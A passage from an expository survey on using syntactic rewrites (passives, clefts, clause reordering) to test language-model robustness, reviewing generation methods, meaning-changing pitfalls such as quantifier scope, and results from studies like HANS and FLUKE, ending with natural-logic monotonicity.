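| Active to passive | The clinic ordered 40 doses. | 40 doses were ordered by the clinic. |
| It-cleft | The clinic ordered 40 doses. | It was the clinic that ordered 40 doses. |
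| Wh-cleft | The clinic ordered 40 doses. | What the clinic ordered was 40 doses. |
| Fronting | The clinic had used 12 doses by Friday. | By Friday, the clinic had used 12 doses. |
| Extraposition | That the fridge failed worried the nurse. | It worried the nurse that the fridge failed. |
| Dative alternation | The nurse gave the patient a dose. | The nurse gave a dose to the patient. |
| Clause to relative clause | The clinic ordered 40 doses and used 12 of them. | The clinic, which ordered 40 doses, used 12 of them. |
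| Clause to noun phrase | The nurse complained because the doses arrived late. | The nurse complained because of the late arrival of the doses. |
| Reordering clauses | If the fridge fails, the doses will spoil. | The doses will spoil if the fridge fails. |
| Splitting (merging is the reverse) | The clinic ordered 40 doses and used 12 of them. | The clinic ordered 40 doses. It used 12 of them. |

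The noun-phrase example is a borderline fit for the definition, because it replaces the verb "arrived" with the noun "arrival". Support verb constructions, which change "request" to "make a request", are a similar case. The added verb has almost no meaning of its own, so it seems reasonable to allow it.

Most of these operations apply only to some sentences. A sentence needs an object to be made passive, and some verbs don't allow the passive even when they have one: "Each dose cost $3" cannot become "$3 was cost by each dose". *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) notes that the dative alternation has similar exceptions. For example, "The nurse explained the risks to the patient" cannot become "The nurse explained the patient the risks".

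Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tried to rewrite 239 policy statements in four ways. They obtained valid wh-clefts for 238 statements and it-clefts for 236, but passives (or actives, where the original was passive) for only 194 and support verb constructions for only 122. A difference in flip rate between two operations could therefore come partly from the different sets of statements they were tested on. Comparing the operations only on statements that allow both would remove this problem.

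### Rules over a parse tree

The most transparent automatic method is a hand-written rule. A parser first divides the sentence into nested phrases and labels each one:

(S (NP The clinic) (VP ordered (NP 40 doses)))

A rule for making a sentence passive matches a subject noun phrase followed by a verb and an object noun phrase. It moves the object to the front, adds a form of "be" that agrees with the object and keeps the original tense, changes the verb to its past participle, and places the old subject after "by".

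The tester knows exactly what such a rule does to a sentence. But each rule covers only one construction, a parsing error usually produces a bad variant, and the rule operates on labels without regard to meaning. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) gives an example of how a rule can change the meaning. Moving a phrase to the end turns "The student from the university wrote the essay" into "The student wrote the essay from the university", which makes the essay seem to come from the university. Making the result passive gives "The essay was written from the university by the student", which suggests a third meaning, that the student was at the university while writing.

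Hybrid methods use rules only to choose the operation, and a language model then rewrites the text, as in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026).

### Trained rewriting systems

From about 2018, researchers trained neural networks specifically to rewrite sentences. Prompting a general-purpose model has since largely replaced these systems, but the older work measured problems that still matter. *Content preserving text generation with attribute controls* (2018), for instance, describes a model that could set a sentence's tense, mood, negation and voice. The model produced the requested voice 90% of the time, compared with 97% or 98% for the other three attributes, and it tended to distort the content when changing voice.

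*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) presents a network that takes a sentence and a target parse and writes a paraphrase with that structure. The training data came from a corpus of over 50 million sentence pairs, each consisting of an English sentence and an English machine translation of its Czech counterpart. The researchers parsed both sentences, gave the network the first sentence and the parse of the second, and trained it to produce the second. They also used the pairs in reverse.

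Writing out a full target parse is tedious, so a user could instead supply a template with only the top two levels of the parse tree. The template for "She drove home." is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A second network expanded the template into a full parse, which the first network then used to write the sentence.

The top two levels of the network's output matched the target parse 64.5% of the time when the network received the true parse of a reference paraphrase, and 51.6% of the time when it received a parse expanded from a template. The expanded parses matched their templates 99.9% of the time, so most of the mismatches arose when the network wrote the sentence. Human raters judged 62.3% of the template-based outputs to be grammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all, even after an automatic filter had removed the worst ones. Plain back-translation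 did about equally well, at 65.0% and 17.7%.

Some templates did not suit the sentence. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and an unsuitable template, the network wrote "look at the time the thief comes". A better template gave "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". This moves the clause to the front as intended, but it also replaces two content words and drops "seem". The training pairs contained similar substitutions, and the training did not discourage the network from copying them. Under the strict definition, this output is a paraphrase.

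Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, addressed the problem of unsuitable templates by proposing new word orders for each sentence individually. Their method works as follows:

1. A program replaces two phrases in the parse tree with their labels. "If it continues to rain I will carry an umbrella" might become "If S I will VP".
2. A first model rewrites this skeleton, for example as "I will VP if S". Aligning the two skeletons gives a new order for their parts.
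3. The program repeats this inside the hidden phrases and combines the results into an order for the whole sentence.
4. A second model receives the original words, together with numbers that encode their desired order, and writes the paraphrase.

The second model uses the requested order as a guide but can depart from it, which lets it recover from a bad suggestion but weakens control over the output. On 10,000 test sentences, an automatic similarity filter rejected 15.9% of the outputs, compared with 40.6% for the network from Iyyer and colleagues and 12.7% for a model with no syntactic guidance. Choosing an order to suit the sentence therefore removed most of the extra rejections seen with syntactic guidance.

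Raters found that 32.9% of the outputs that had passed the filter were still not paraphrases. The figure for the older network was 39.3%, about twice the rate in its own evaluation, so these percentages depend heavily on the sentences and the raters. In one example, the original sentence warns against using something if "the integrity of this container is compromised" while a product is being prepared. The rewrite begins "this container should not be used if the product is compromised". It changes the order of the clauses as requested, but the damage is now to the product instead of the container.

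*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lets the user control who does what to whom in a sentence. A program called a semantic role labeler first finds the agent (who acts), the patient (who or what the action affects), and details such as place and time. Tailor puts this information in codes before the sentence and leaves blanks where new text may go. For example, in the codes for "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the verb's code specifies "comfort", past tense and active voice. If the user changes "active" to "passive", the model should write "the athlete was comforted by the doctor". The user can also move a phrase by moving a blank, and can leave parts of the sentence outside the blanks to help protect them from accidental edits.

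A model trained only on correct examples may ignore the codes when they specify something unusual. If the codes specify an operating room, with an athlete as the agent and a doctor as the patient (the one acted on), the model might still write that the doctor comforted the athlete. Ross and colleagues therefore added 541,000 examples whose codes did not fit the sentence and trained the model to be less likely to produce those sentences from those codes. In a test with random changes to the codes, the output had the requested voice 81.6% of the time and the requested phrase content 64.5% of the time. Some of the random combinations were impossible to satisfy, so deliberate edits should succeed more often. Mistakes by the role labeler still carry over into the variants.

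The division into syntactic rewriting, expansion and abstraction, and data recombination also comes from Ross and colleagues. Their syntactic rewriting category is broader, since it includes changing the tense and swapping agent and patient. Either change can make a true sentence false, so these rewrites belong in tests where the answer is meant to change, or the answer must be checked separately.

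### Prompting a language model

A tester can now ask a language model to rewrite a sentence, and the wording of the request determines which family of perturbation the result belongs to. *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (2024) gives one-line prompts for passives, clefts and reordered phrases, each with an instruction to use the same words as the original. By contrast, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt for "a loose paraphrase" with a different structure and explicitly allows synonyms. The study then kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65. This filter was sensible for the study's purpose, but it favors pairs with different vocabulary, which a strict syntactic test should exclude.

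Huang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B a much stricter prompt for changes of voice. They told it to change nothing else and to preserve every name, number, tense, modal verb, quantifier (a word such as "every" or "some") and negation. The model had to keep the agent in a phrase with "by", and to mark a sentence "not applicable" if it could not change the voice. The researchers then checked every rewrite by hand, but they acknowledge that small changes in meaning may remain. Belem and colleagues found many shifts in certainty despite similar instructions.

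Prompting gives less reliable control when the tester wants one exact structure. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, gave GPT-4 parse trees with the words blanked out and asked for sentences to fit them. An exact match occurred 17.6% of the time, or 19.5% with five examples in the prompt. GPT-4 often added words that the tree had no place for, such as "big" in "There is clearly a big problem". Even when the prompt contained a sentence with the right structure, only 31.8% of the outputs matched. GPT-4 is now old, and converting a sentence to the passive is probably far easier than matching an arbitrary tree, so current models may need less help with ordinary rewrites.

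For cases where the exact tree matters, Xefteri and colleagues propose choosing sentences according to both their fluency and their structure:

P(y | t) = p(y) φ(t | y) / Z(t)

Here y is a sentence and t is the target tree. The language model gives p(y), the probability of the sentence, and a separate tagger gives φ(t | y), the probability that the sentence has that tree. Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible sentence, so the method instead extends a small set of partial sentences word by word, scores how well each fits the tree so far, and sometimes replaces poor candidates with copies of good ones.

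The best version of this method raised Llama 3 8B's F1 score (a measure of how many phrases two trees share, from 0 to 100) from 35 to about 93. GPT-4 scored 53 with five examples. But the method finds fluent sentences with the right structure regardless of meaning, so a tester would have to add a third factor to the formula to favor sentences with the same meaning as the seed.

A simpler option is to check the output and let the model try again. In *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024), a parser checks whether a rewrite has the requested structure, and a classifier checks whether it is a paraphrase. The model receives both results and can revise its answer. The paper's score averages the two checks, so a sentence with perfect structure but the wrong meaning still gets half the full score. An invariance test needs rewrites that pass both checks.

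### When a rewrite changes the meaning

Even a perfectly executed operation can change the truth conditions. Consider "Every nurse speaks two languages" and its passive, "Two languages are spoken by every nurse". The first sentence is naturally true if one nurse speaks English and French and another speaks Spanish and Hindi. The passive suggests that there are two particular languages that all the nurses speak. The difference is one of scope, i.e. which quantifier depends on the other:

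- For every nurse, there are two languages that the nurse speaks.
- There are two languages such that every nurse speaks them.

The second statement entails the first, but not the reverse. Both English sentences allow either reading to some extent. According to *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025), English speakers generally prefer the reading in which the first quantifier takes wider scope. Changing the order of the quantifiers can therefore change the preferred reading even if both remain possible.

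Switching between active and passive can change the answer to an arithmetic problem, because these problems often contain words like "each" and "every". If each of 4 nurses vaccinated 3 patients, most readers will count 12 patients. "Three patients were vaccinated by each of 4 nurses" can more easily mean that there were only 3 patients, each vaccinated by all 4 nurses. Negation can cause a similar change in meaning. If nurses vaccinated 500 of 1,000 patients, "Many patients were not vaccinated by the nurses" is true, but "The nurses did not vaccinate many patients" is false on its usual reading. The safest policy is to exclude sentences with two quantifiers, or with a quantifier and a negation, from automatic rewriting.

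Passives also make it easy to lose information. In the original clinic question, the clinic had used 12 doses, but in the passive variant 12 doses "had been used", with no mention of who used them. The original entails the variant but not the reverse, so under the strict definition the variant includes a small abstraction. The answer is still 28, so the variant remains valid for an invariance test of the arithmetic, but it would not be valid if the question asked who had used the doses. Adding "by the clinic" restores the missing information but makes the sentence clumsier.

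Clefts add a presupposition, an assumption built into the sentence. "It was the clinic that ordered 40 doses" presupposes that somebody ordered 40 doses and suggests that nobody else did. The negated form, "It was not the clinic that ordered 40 doses", still implies that somebody ordered them, whereas "The clinic did not order 40 doses" leaves open whether anybody did. Rewriting a sentence as a cleft is therefore fairly safe for a plain statement of fact, but riskier for a question or a negated sentence.

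It is riskier still when the task is to judge an opinion. Huang and colleagues rewrite the statement "Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry" as an it-cleft that begins "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". The cleft changes "a" to "the" and suggests a contrast with other documents. Someone could agree with the original but object to the cleft because they think organizers should also be able to ask for a negative test. If a model's agreement drops slightly after this rewrite, the drop may be a correct response to the change in meaning.

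Changing the order of clauses can break pronouns. Swapping the two halves of the clinic's story gives "A clinic had used 12 of them by Friday and ordered 40 doses of vaccine on Monday", where "them" comes before anything it could refer to. Sometimes the pronoun still works but seems to refer to someone else. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) handles this by manually rewriting Winograd schemas, which are questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. It puts almost all of the 285 items in the passive while keeping the correct referent the same. Manual rewriting is slow but hard to avoid when the question tests the pronoun itself.

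Clause order can also convey the order of events. "The nurse checked the label and opened the vial" implies that the nurse checked first. Reversing the clauses implies the opposite, unless the tester adds a word like "after". Conditional sentences are safer to reorder because "if" marks the condition wherever the clause appears.

Finally, the available rewrites depend on the language. English uses word order to show who did what, so swapping subject and object requires a passive or a similar construction. In German, "Die Klinik bestellte den Impfstoff" and "Den Impfstoff bestellte die Klinik" both mean that the clinic ordered the vaccine, because "den" marks the vaccine as the object. Testers working in German can therefore move an object to the front without changing the verb. This fails when the articles don't distinguish subject from object. "Die" can mark either, so swapping two feminine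 nouns may reverse who did what. The new order also changes the emphasis, much as a cleft does in English. Scope preferences vary between languages too, so a rewrite that is safe in one language may not be safe in translation. Huang, Ross, Xefteri and their colleagues all tested their methods only on English.

### Limits of the family

Syntactic rewriting keeps the content words the same, so it cannot show whether a model would understand a synonym or a technical term that the seed doesn't contain. The variant also requires no more world knowledge than the seed. If the seed requires the model to know that vaccines need refrigeration, so does the variant.

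Syntactic rewriting also cannot test whether a model responds to changed facts. A model that had memorized "28" as the answer to any question about a clinic and 40 doses would answer every valid rewrite of the clinic question correctly. To detect the memorization, the tester has to change the 12 to another number and see whether the model's answer changes.

A failure can also be hard to interpret because some grammatical structures are harder than others. The Winograd study notes that people find passive sentences harder to process than active ones. If a model does worse on passives, the tester needs human results on the same variants to know whether people make fewer mistakes than the model.

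## What syntactic rewriting shows about language models

### Word order in early inference models

Early experiments with sentence structure tested models that judge whether a premise entails a hypothesis. One of the best was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After training on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labeled sentence pairs, it correctly judged 84% of new pairs from the same source.

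McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether such models use the shortcut of answering "entailed" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This works well on MNLI, where 2,158 training pairs support the shortcut and only 261 contradict it. But it fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Narrower versions fail too. A model that accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise will label "The actor danced" as entailed by "The doctor near the actor danced". One that accepts any complete clause will label "The artist slept" as entailed by "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

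The researchers built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT and three other models were nearly always right on the first half, but their accuracy on the second half was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

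Nearly all of the models' errors were on pairs whose correct answer was "not entailed", and difficulty alone would not explain this imbalance. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the pairs to people. Three linguists averaged 97%, and 95 online workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study had found for similar workers on MNLI. HANS was therefore harder for people too, but the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was "entailed" (75%) or "not entailed" (77%).

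*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests two explanations for BERT's failures. BERT might lack the relevant grammatical information, or it might have it but not use it, because word order matters in so few MNLI examples. If the second explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others. The researchers swapped the subject and object in MNLI sentences, labeled the resulting pairs "not entailed", and added up to 1,215 of them to the training data. Accuracy on pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

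Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. On pairs with relative clauses, for example, it rose from 33% to 83%. Adding randomly shuffled sentences did not help. These results support the second explanation for most constructions, but not for passives. BERT got only 13% of the passive pairs right after training on the swapped pairs, and 1% when passive sentences were added instead, so it may have lacked the information it needed for passives. Training on the swapped pairs also made BERT worse on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer.

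### Synonyms and syntax in 23 models

BERT is very small by current standards, so these results provide little evidence about later models. Kostić and colleagues tested 23 later models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. The models whose sizes are public range from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and SQuAD consists of questions answered with a phrase from a given passage. AMEGA has 135 open-ended clinical questions, and another model marks the answers against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

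The researchers made two variants of each benchmark. In one, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. In the other, it rewrote the main clause of sentences using one of eight operations, such as changing active to passive or the reverse. A parser found which operations suited each sentence, and a program picked one of these at random.

| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop from synonyms | 7.72 points | 3.38 points | 1.25 of 50 |
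| Average drop from syntax | 1.64 points | 2.72 points | 0.54 of 50 |
| Models with a significant drop, synonyms | 22 of 23 | 21 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Models with a significant drop, syntax | 19 of 23 | 17 of 23 | 5 of 23 |
| Rank correlation with the original, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Rank correlation with the original, syntax | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

(The average drops for SQuAD use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the significance counts use exact matches.)

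Syntactic changes raised five models' scores on AMEGA by at most 0.8 points and the smallest model's score on MMLU by 0.5 points. None of these gains was significant by McNemar's test, so they are weak evidence that rewriting can help.

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. There are 253 pairs among 23 models, so a value of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs switched. Some models moved several places, such as GPT-OSS-120b, which went from 14th to 9th after syntactic changes to SQuAD. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle. That seems fair for choosing between models with similar scores, but the rewrites rarely put a weak model above a strong one.

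They also conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammar. However, the two kinds of variant in this comparison differ in how much they change the text.

One example is a question about which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The syntactic variant rearranges the question and leaves the answer options unchanged. The synonym variant changes words in the question and in all four options, and the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities". Only the original phrase is the name of a theory, so the synonym variant is harder for people too.

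The paper reports no human check of the variants, so the number of such cases is unknown. But on SQuAD, where Llama was instructed not to alter the answer phrase, replacing synonyms hurt performance only slightly more than changing syntax. Much of the large gap between the two on MMLU could therefore come from damaged technical terms.

Larger models lost more points to synonyms on MMLU (the correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.84) but fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA. Part of the MMLU result is a floor effect. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would give, so its score had little room to fall. Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-120b each lost 9.7 points, but this was a larger share of the smaller model's score (15%, compared with 11%).

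### Variants that people have checked

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small change to items from six tasks, then checked the variants. For the four classification tasks, annotators rejected variants that were not fluent or lacked the intended change, and 76% of the changes of grammatical voice passed. Annotators then chose the correct answer for the variants without seeing the original answer. The researchers checked the other two tasks themselves. This left about 100 variants for each kind of change in each task.

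The table shows average flip rates, calculated as flips in both directions divided by all items. For named entities, the figure is the average change in each item's F1 score. The averages cover eight models for the first three tasks and five for the last two.

| Task | Active to passive | Casual style | Spelling error | Capitalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 26.2% | 15.8% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
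| Finding named entities | 7.7% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Spotting contradictions in dialogue | 6.6% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Following instructions | 9.8% | 11.0% | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| School arithmetic | 2.6% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |

Rewriting sentences in the passive had ten times as large an effect on pronoun tasks as on arithmetic tasks. This makes sense because the passive changes which person is the grammatical subject, and readers often take a pronoun to refer to the subject. In arithmetic, the quantities stay the same whichever noun comes first. A model's flip rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to its flip rate on another.

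In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes usually cause more flips than corruptions such as typos. Brittlebench found roughly the opposite, with word-level corruptions reducing accuracy far more than paraphrases. The two results are compatible, since FLUKE makes minimal edits and a text with one misspelt word is easy to read. FLUKE's fluent changes also include negation, which often changes the correct answer and caused some of the highest flip rates. In *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya found that models for Indian languages were slightly less susceptible to linguistic changes than to non-linguistic ones. There is probably no general ranking of the two kinds of change.

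Llama 3.1 70B was more robust than the 8B version, but the 405B version showed no further improvement. On arithmetic, the flip rate for passives was 11% for 8B, 2% for 70B and 6% for 405B, though with 100 items the difference between the last two is only four questions. Negation remained difficult at every size, with flip rates of 22%, 17% and 18%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had no consistent advantage. Averaged over all changes to the arithmetic problems, the flip rate was 1.6% for GPT-5 and 2.0% for DeepSeek R1, against 2.7% to 5.5% for three models without such training. But on named entities the two reasoning models did worse, at 9.3% and 13.0% against 6.4% to 7.5%. Some of this may be sampling noise, because the reasoning models ran at a temperature of 1 and the others at zero, and the study did not subtract the flips that a plain rerun would cause.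 Telling GPT-5 what kind of change had been made to the text had no consistent effect. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have lower rates.

### Grammatical templates and subject matter

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) proposes that models learn to associate certain grammatical templates with certain subjects, which would explain why their answers can depend on sentence structure. A template here is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography often have the form "Where is Paris located?", a model may treat that form as a sign that the answer is a country. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar sequence of parts of speech.

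To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, covering relations such as a place's country or a book's author. They gave each relation its own template and worded all the templates neutrally. For example, a sentence about a country might say that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They then trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 such examples. At test time, they used each fact with its own template and with templates from other subjects. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter version:

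| Wording of the template | Fact's own template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The antonym result is the best evidence that form can override meaning, because the model completed the sentence with the same fact even when the wording denied or reversed the relation. But the result for random words does not fit the proposed mechanism well. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, accuracy should have stayed high with random words too, but it fell to 13%. High accuracy seems to require a sentence that at least resembles the fluent ones from training.

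The neutral wording is also a limitation. "France has a fundamental association with" could end with "Europe" or "Paris", and in this dataset the template is the main clue to which relation the sentence is about. It is useful for a model to learn this clue, and some confusion is expected when the clue changes. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn such associations, but not how often they learn them from ordinary text.

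Shaib and colleagues also tested models already in use, with templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. They called a template "in-domain" for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and "cross-domain" otherwise. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo 2 7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy did not drop.

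These drops are hard to interpret because the researchers sorted the templates by whether the model had succeeded with them. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason will tend to do better on close copies of prompts it got right than on close copies of prompts it got wrong. OLMo 2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on that data. Its in-domain accuracy was only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which by the paper's criteria looks more like reliance on particular words than on syntax. The study did not cover reasoning models. It reports that such associations can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

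### Word order in Hindi and Malayalam

If models prefer familiar structures, they might do worse in languages whose word order differs from that of English. Hindi normally puts the verb at the end, so a question's conditions tend to come before the request. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether this order helps explain why models are worse at turning questions into database queries in Indian languages than in English. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite move the request to the front of each Hindi question, as in English, and checked automatically that names and numbers were preserved.

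Rewriting Hindi questions in an English-like word order did not improve accuracy. On 193 questions, the accuracy of three models fell by 2.1, 5.2 and 2.1 points, and only the second drop came close to statistical significance (p = 0.052). The test is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that Hindi's usual word order limits these models' accuracy. The small drops could equally come from rewrites that sound unnatural in Hindi, which checks on names and numbers would not detect.

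In Malayalam, as in German, changing the word order can change the emphasis. Namboodiripad (2017) quotes a line from a Malayalam translation of the Ramayana that puts the verb first, literally "saw I Sita", because the speaker, Hanuman, needs to stress that he did see her.

### Simpler syntax and arithmetic

Rewriting can also go from complex to simple. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) matched each arithmetic problem that a model had answered wrongly with a grammatically similar one it had answered correctly. They then asked Llama 3 to rewrite the failed problem in the style of the solved one, and tested the original model again. They did this for five open models on four benchmarks.

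Accuracy rose in every case. On GSM8K, the gains ranged from 4.3 points for Qwen (84.5% to 88.9%) to 11.7 points for Granite (24.0% to 35.7%). After rewriting, each model correctly answered between 13% and 32% of the questions it had previously got wrong.

Accuracy couldn't fall in this study, because the researchers rewrote only the problems that a model had failed. They didn't rewrite the solved problems, so the study doesn't measure how many right answers would become wrong. Llama's gain of 7.8 points on GSM8K would disappear if rewriting changed about 10% of its originally correct answers to wrong ones. The study also has no control that rewords the problems while keeping their syntax equally complex, so some of the corrected answers may just reflect a second attempt with different words.

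Some of the rewrites change more than syntax. For example, one omits a problem's opening statement that "Linus works for a trading company". Removing an irrelevant detail is a form of abstraction, and it could help a model for reasons unrelated to grammar. The researchers judged that all ten pairs they checked by hand kept their meaning, but ten pairs are too few to show how common such deletions are.

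Williamson and colleagues also report that failed problems were more complex than solved ones. Their measure comes from a theory of human sentence processing, in which a sentence is harder when related words are far apart or when the reader has to wait for an expected word:

complexity = (integration / referents) + (peak storage / length) + referents

"Referents" is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the problem. "Integration" counts the referents that stand between grammatically linked words, and "peak storage" is the largest number of grammatical expectations open at once. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" has five referents and an integration cost of 1, so the first term is 0.2 and the last is 5.

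The last term dominates the score, and it grows with the length of the problem. On GSM8K, failed problems scored 2.8 to 5.2 higher than solved ones, which may be mostly because they mentioned a few more things. Longer problems also often need more steps of arithmetic, so the score can't show that syntax caused the failures.

### Telling the explanations apart

A drop in accuracy after a rewrite could mean that the model relies on surface patterns, that the new sentence is harder to process for people as well, or that the variant is faulty. Some experimental designs can separate these explanations, but a single accuracy figure can't.

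One way to test whether a model relies on shared words or merely finds passives difficult is to pair each rewrite with a similar sentence that has a different meaning. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that relies on shared words will call both entailed, while one that finds passives difficult should make errors on both. HANS contains such pairs, which together with its human results provide unusually strong evidence for a shortcut. None of the later studies has an equally direct test.

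Another approach is to run the same operation in both directions. If passives are just harder, changing active sentences to passive should lower accuracy and changing passive sentences to active should raise it. If a model depends on having seen the original wording in training, both changes should lower accuracy. Kostić and colleagues used both operations but pooled the results in their publication. Separating them would be an easy way to learn more from the existing data.

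People need to check rewritten questions for faults, but FLUKE's results suggest that faulty variants don't fully explain why models change their answers. When pronoun questions were put into the passive, GPT-4o changed its answer on 26% of them and GPT-5 on 9.5%, even though people had approved the variants and supplied the correct answers. However, FLUKE doesn't report human error rates before and after the change, so people might have the same difficulty with these questions.

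## When adding or removing detail keeps the answer the same

The definitions of expansion and abstraction each combine two properties of a text, its length and how much information it contains. These often change together but don't have to, and the expected relation R depends on the information, not the length.

### Length and information

One text says more than another if it rules out more possibilities. Entailment gives a simple test: if A entails B but B does not entail A, then A says more. Here are four ways to change "The clinic ordered 40 doses of vaccine on Monday":

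| Change | Variant | Length | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier restatement | "On Monday the clinic placed an order for vaccine, and the number of doses in the order was 40." | Longer | Same |
| Added information | "The clinic ordered 40 doses of flu vaccine on Monday morning." | Longer | More |
| Compression without loss | "The clinic ordered 40 vaccine doses Monday." | Shorter | Same |
| Generalization | "The clinic ordered vaccine." | Shorter | Less |

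Restatement and compression work in invariance tests for almost any task, except tasks about the wording itself, such as counting words. When an edit changes the information, R depends on the task and on where in the text the edit occurs.

Adding words can also make a text less specific. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Every man sang", which entails the longer "Every man sang or danced". Conversely, deleting "about" from "about 40 doses" makes the phrase shorter but more specific. Sorting variants by word count would therefore mislabel the first change as added detail and the second as removed detail.

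Entailment can't rank two texts if neither follows from the other, as with "The clinic has 6 examination rooms" and "The clinic opened in 2010". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a numerical measure for such cases. For a claim c about a person, it is

I(c) = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of people)

The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. By the same formula, "not born in London" scores about 0.0001 despite the extra word, assuming everyone else in the database was born elsewhere. These scores are rough because the database covers a small and unrepresentative part of humanity. For most tests, it is enough to know which statement entails the other.

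### Replacing a term with a more general or more specific one

Whether replacing a term keeps a true sentence true depends on the term's position in the sentence. This is a central topic of natural logic, which *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (van Benthem, 2007) describes as reasoning directly on the surface form of ordinary language. A position is upward-entailing if a true sentence stays true when a more general term replaces the original, and downward-entailing if it stays true when a more specific term does.

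Suppose that all the nurses in question work at one hospital, so every nurse is a member of the hospital staff.

"Some nurses reported errors" entails "Some hospital staff reported errors", because the nurses who reported errors are staff. It does not entail "Some night-shift nurses reported errors", because those nurses may all work days. "Nurses" is therefore in an upward-entailing position, where replacing a term with a more general one keeps the sentence true.

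In "No nurses reported errors", the word "nurses" is in a downward-entailing position, so the sentence stays true when the noun is made more specific. It entails "No night-shift nurses reported errors" but not "No hospital staff reported errors", because a pharmacist may have reported one.

"Exactly three nurses reported errors" does not entail "Exactly three members of staff reported errors", because a pharmacist may also have reported one, making four. It also does not entail "Exactly three night-shift nurses reported errors", because only two of the three may work nights. Linguists call the position of "nurses" in this sentence non-monotone, because neither removing nor adding detail there is guaranteed to keep the sentence true.

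The rest of the sentence has its own direction. Yanaka and colleagues list the directions for common determiners, including these:

| Determiner | The noun after it | The rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| some, a, several, a few | Upward | Upward |
| every, each, all | Downward | Upward |
| no, few, at most three | Downward | Downward |
| most, the, both | Non-monotone | Upward |
| exactly three | Non-monotone | Non-monotone |

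"Every nurse reported an error" therefore entails "Every night-shift nurse reported a problem", which makes one term more specific and the other more general.

Downward operators can also cancel each other, as two minus signs do in multiplication. MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, give the example "Nobody can enter without a valid passport", which entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". "Without" reverses the direction of entailment and "nobody" reverses it again, so replacing "valid passport" with the more general "passport" keeps the sentence true.

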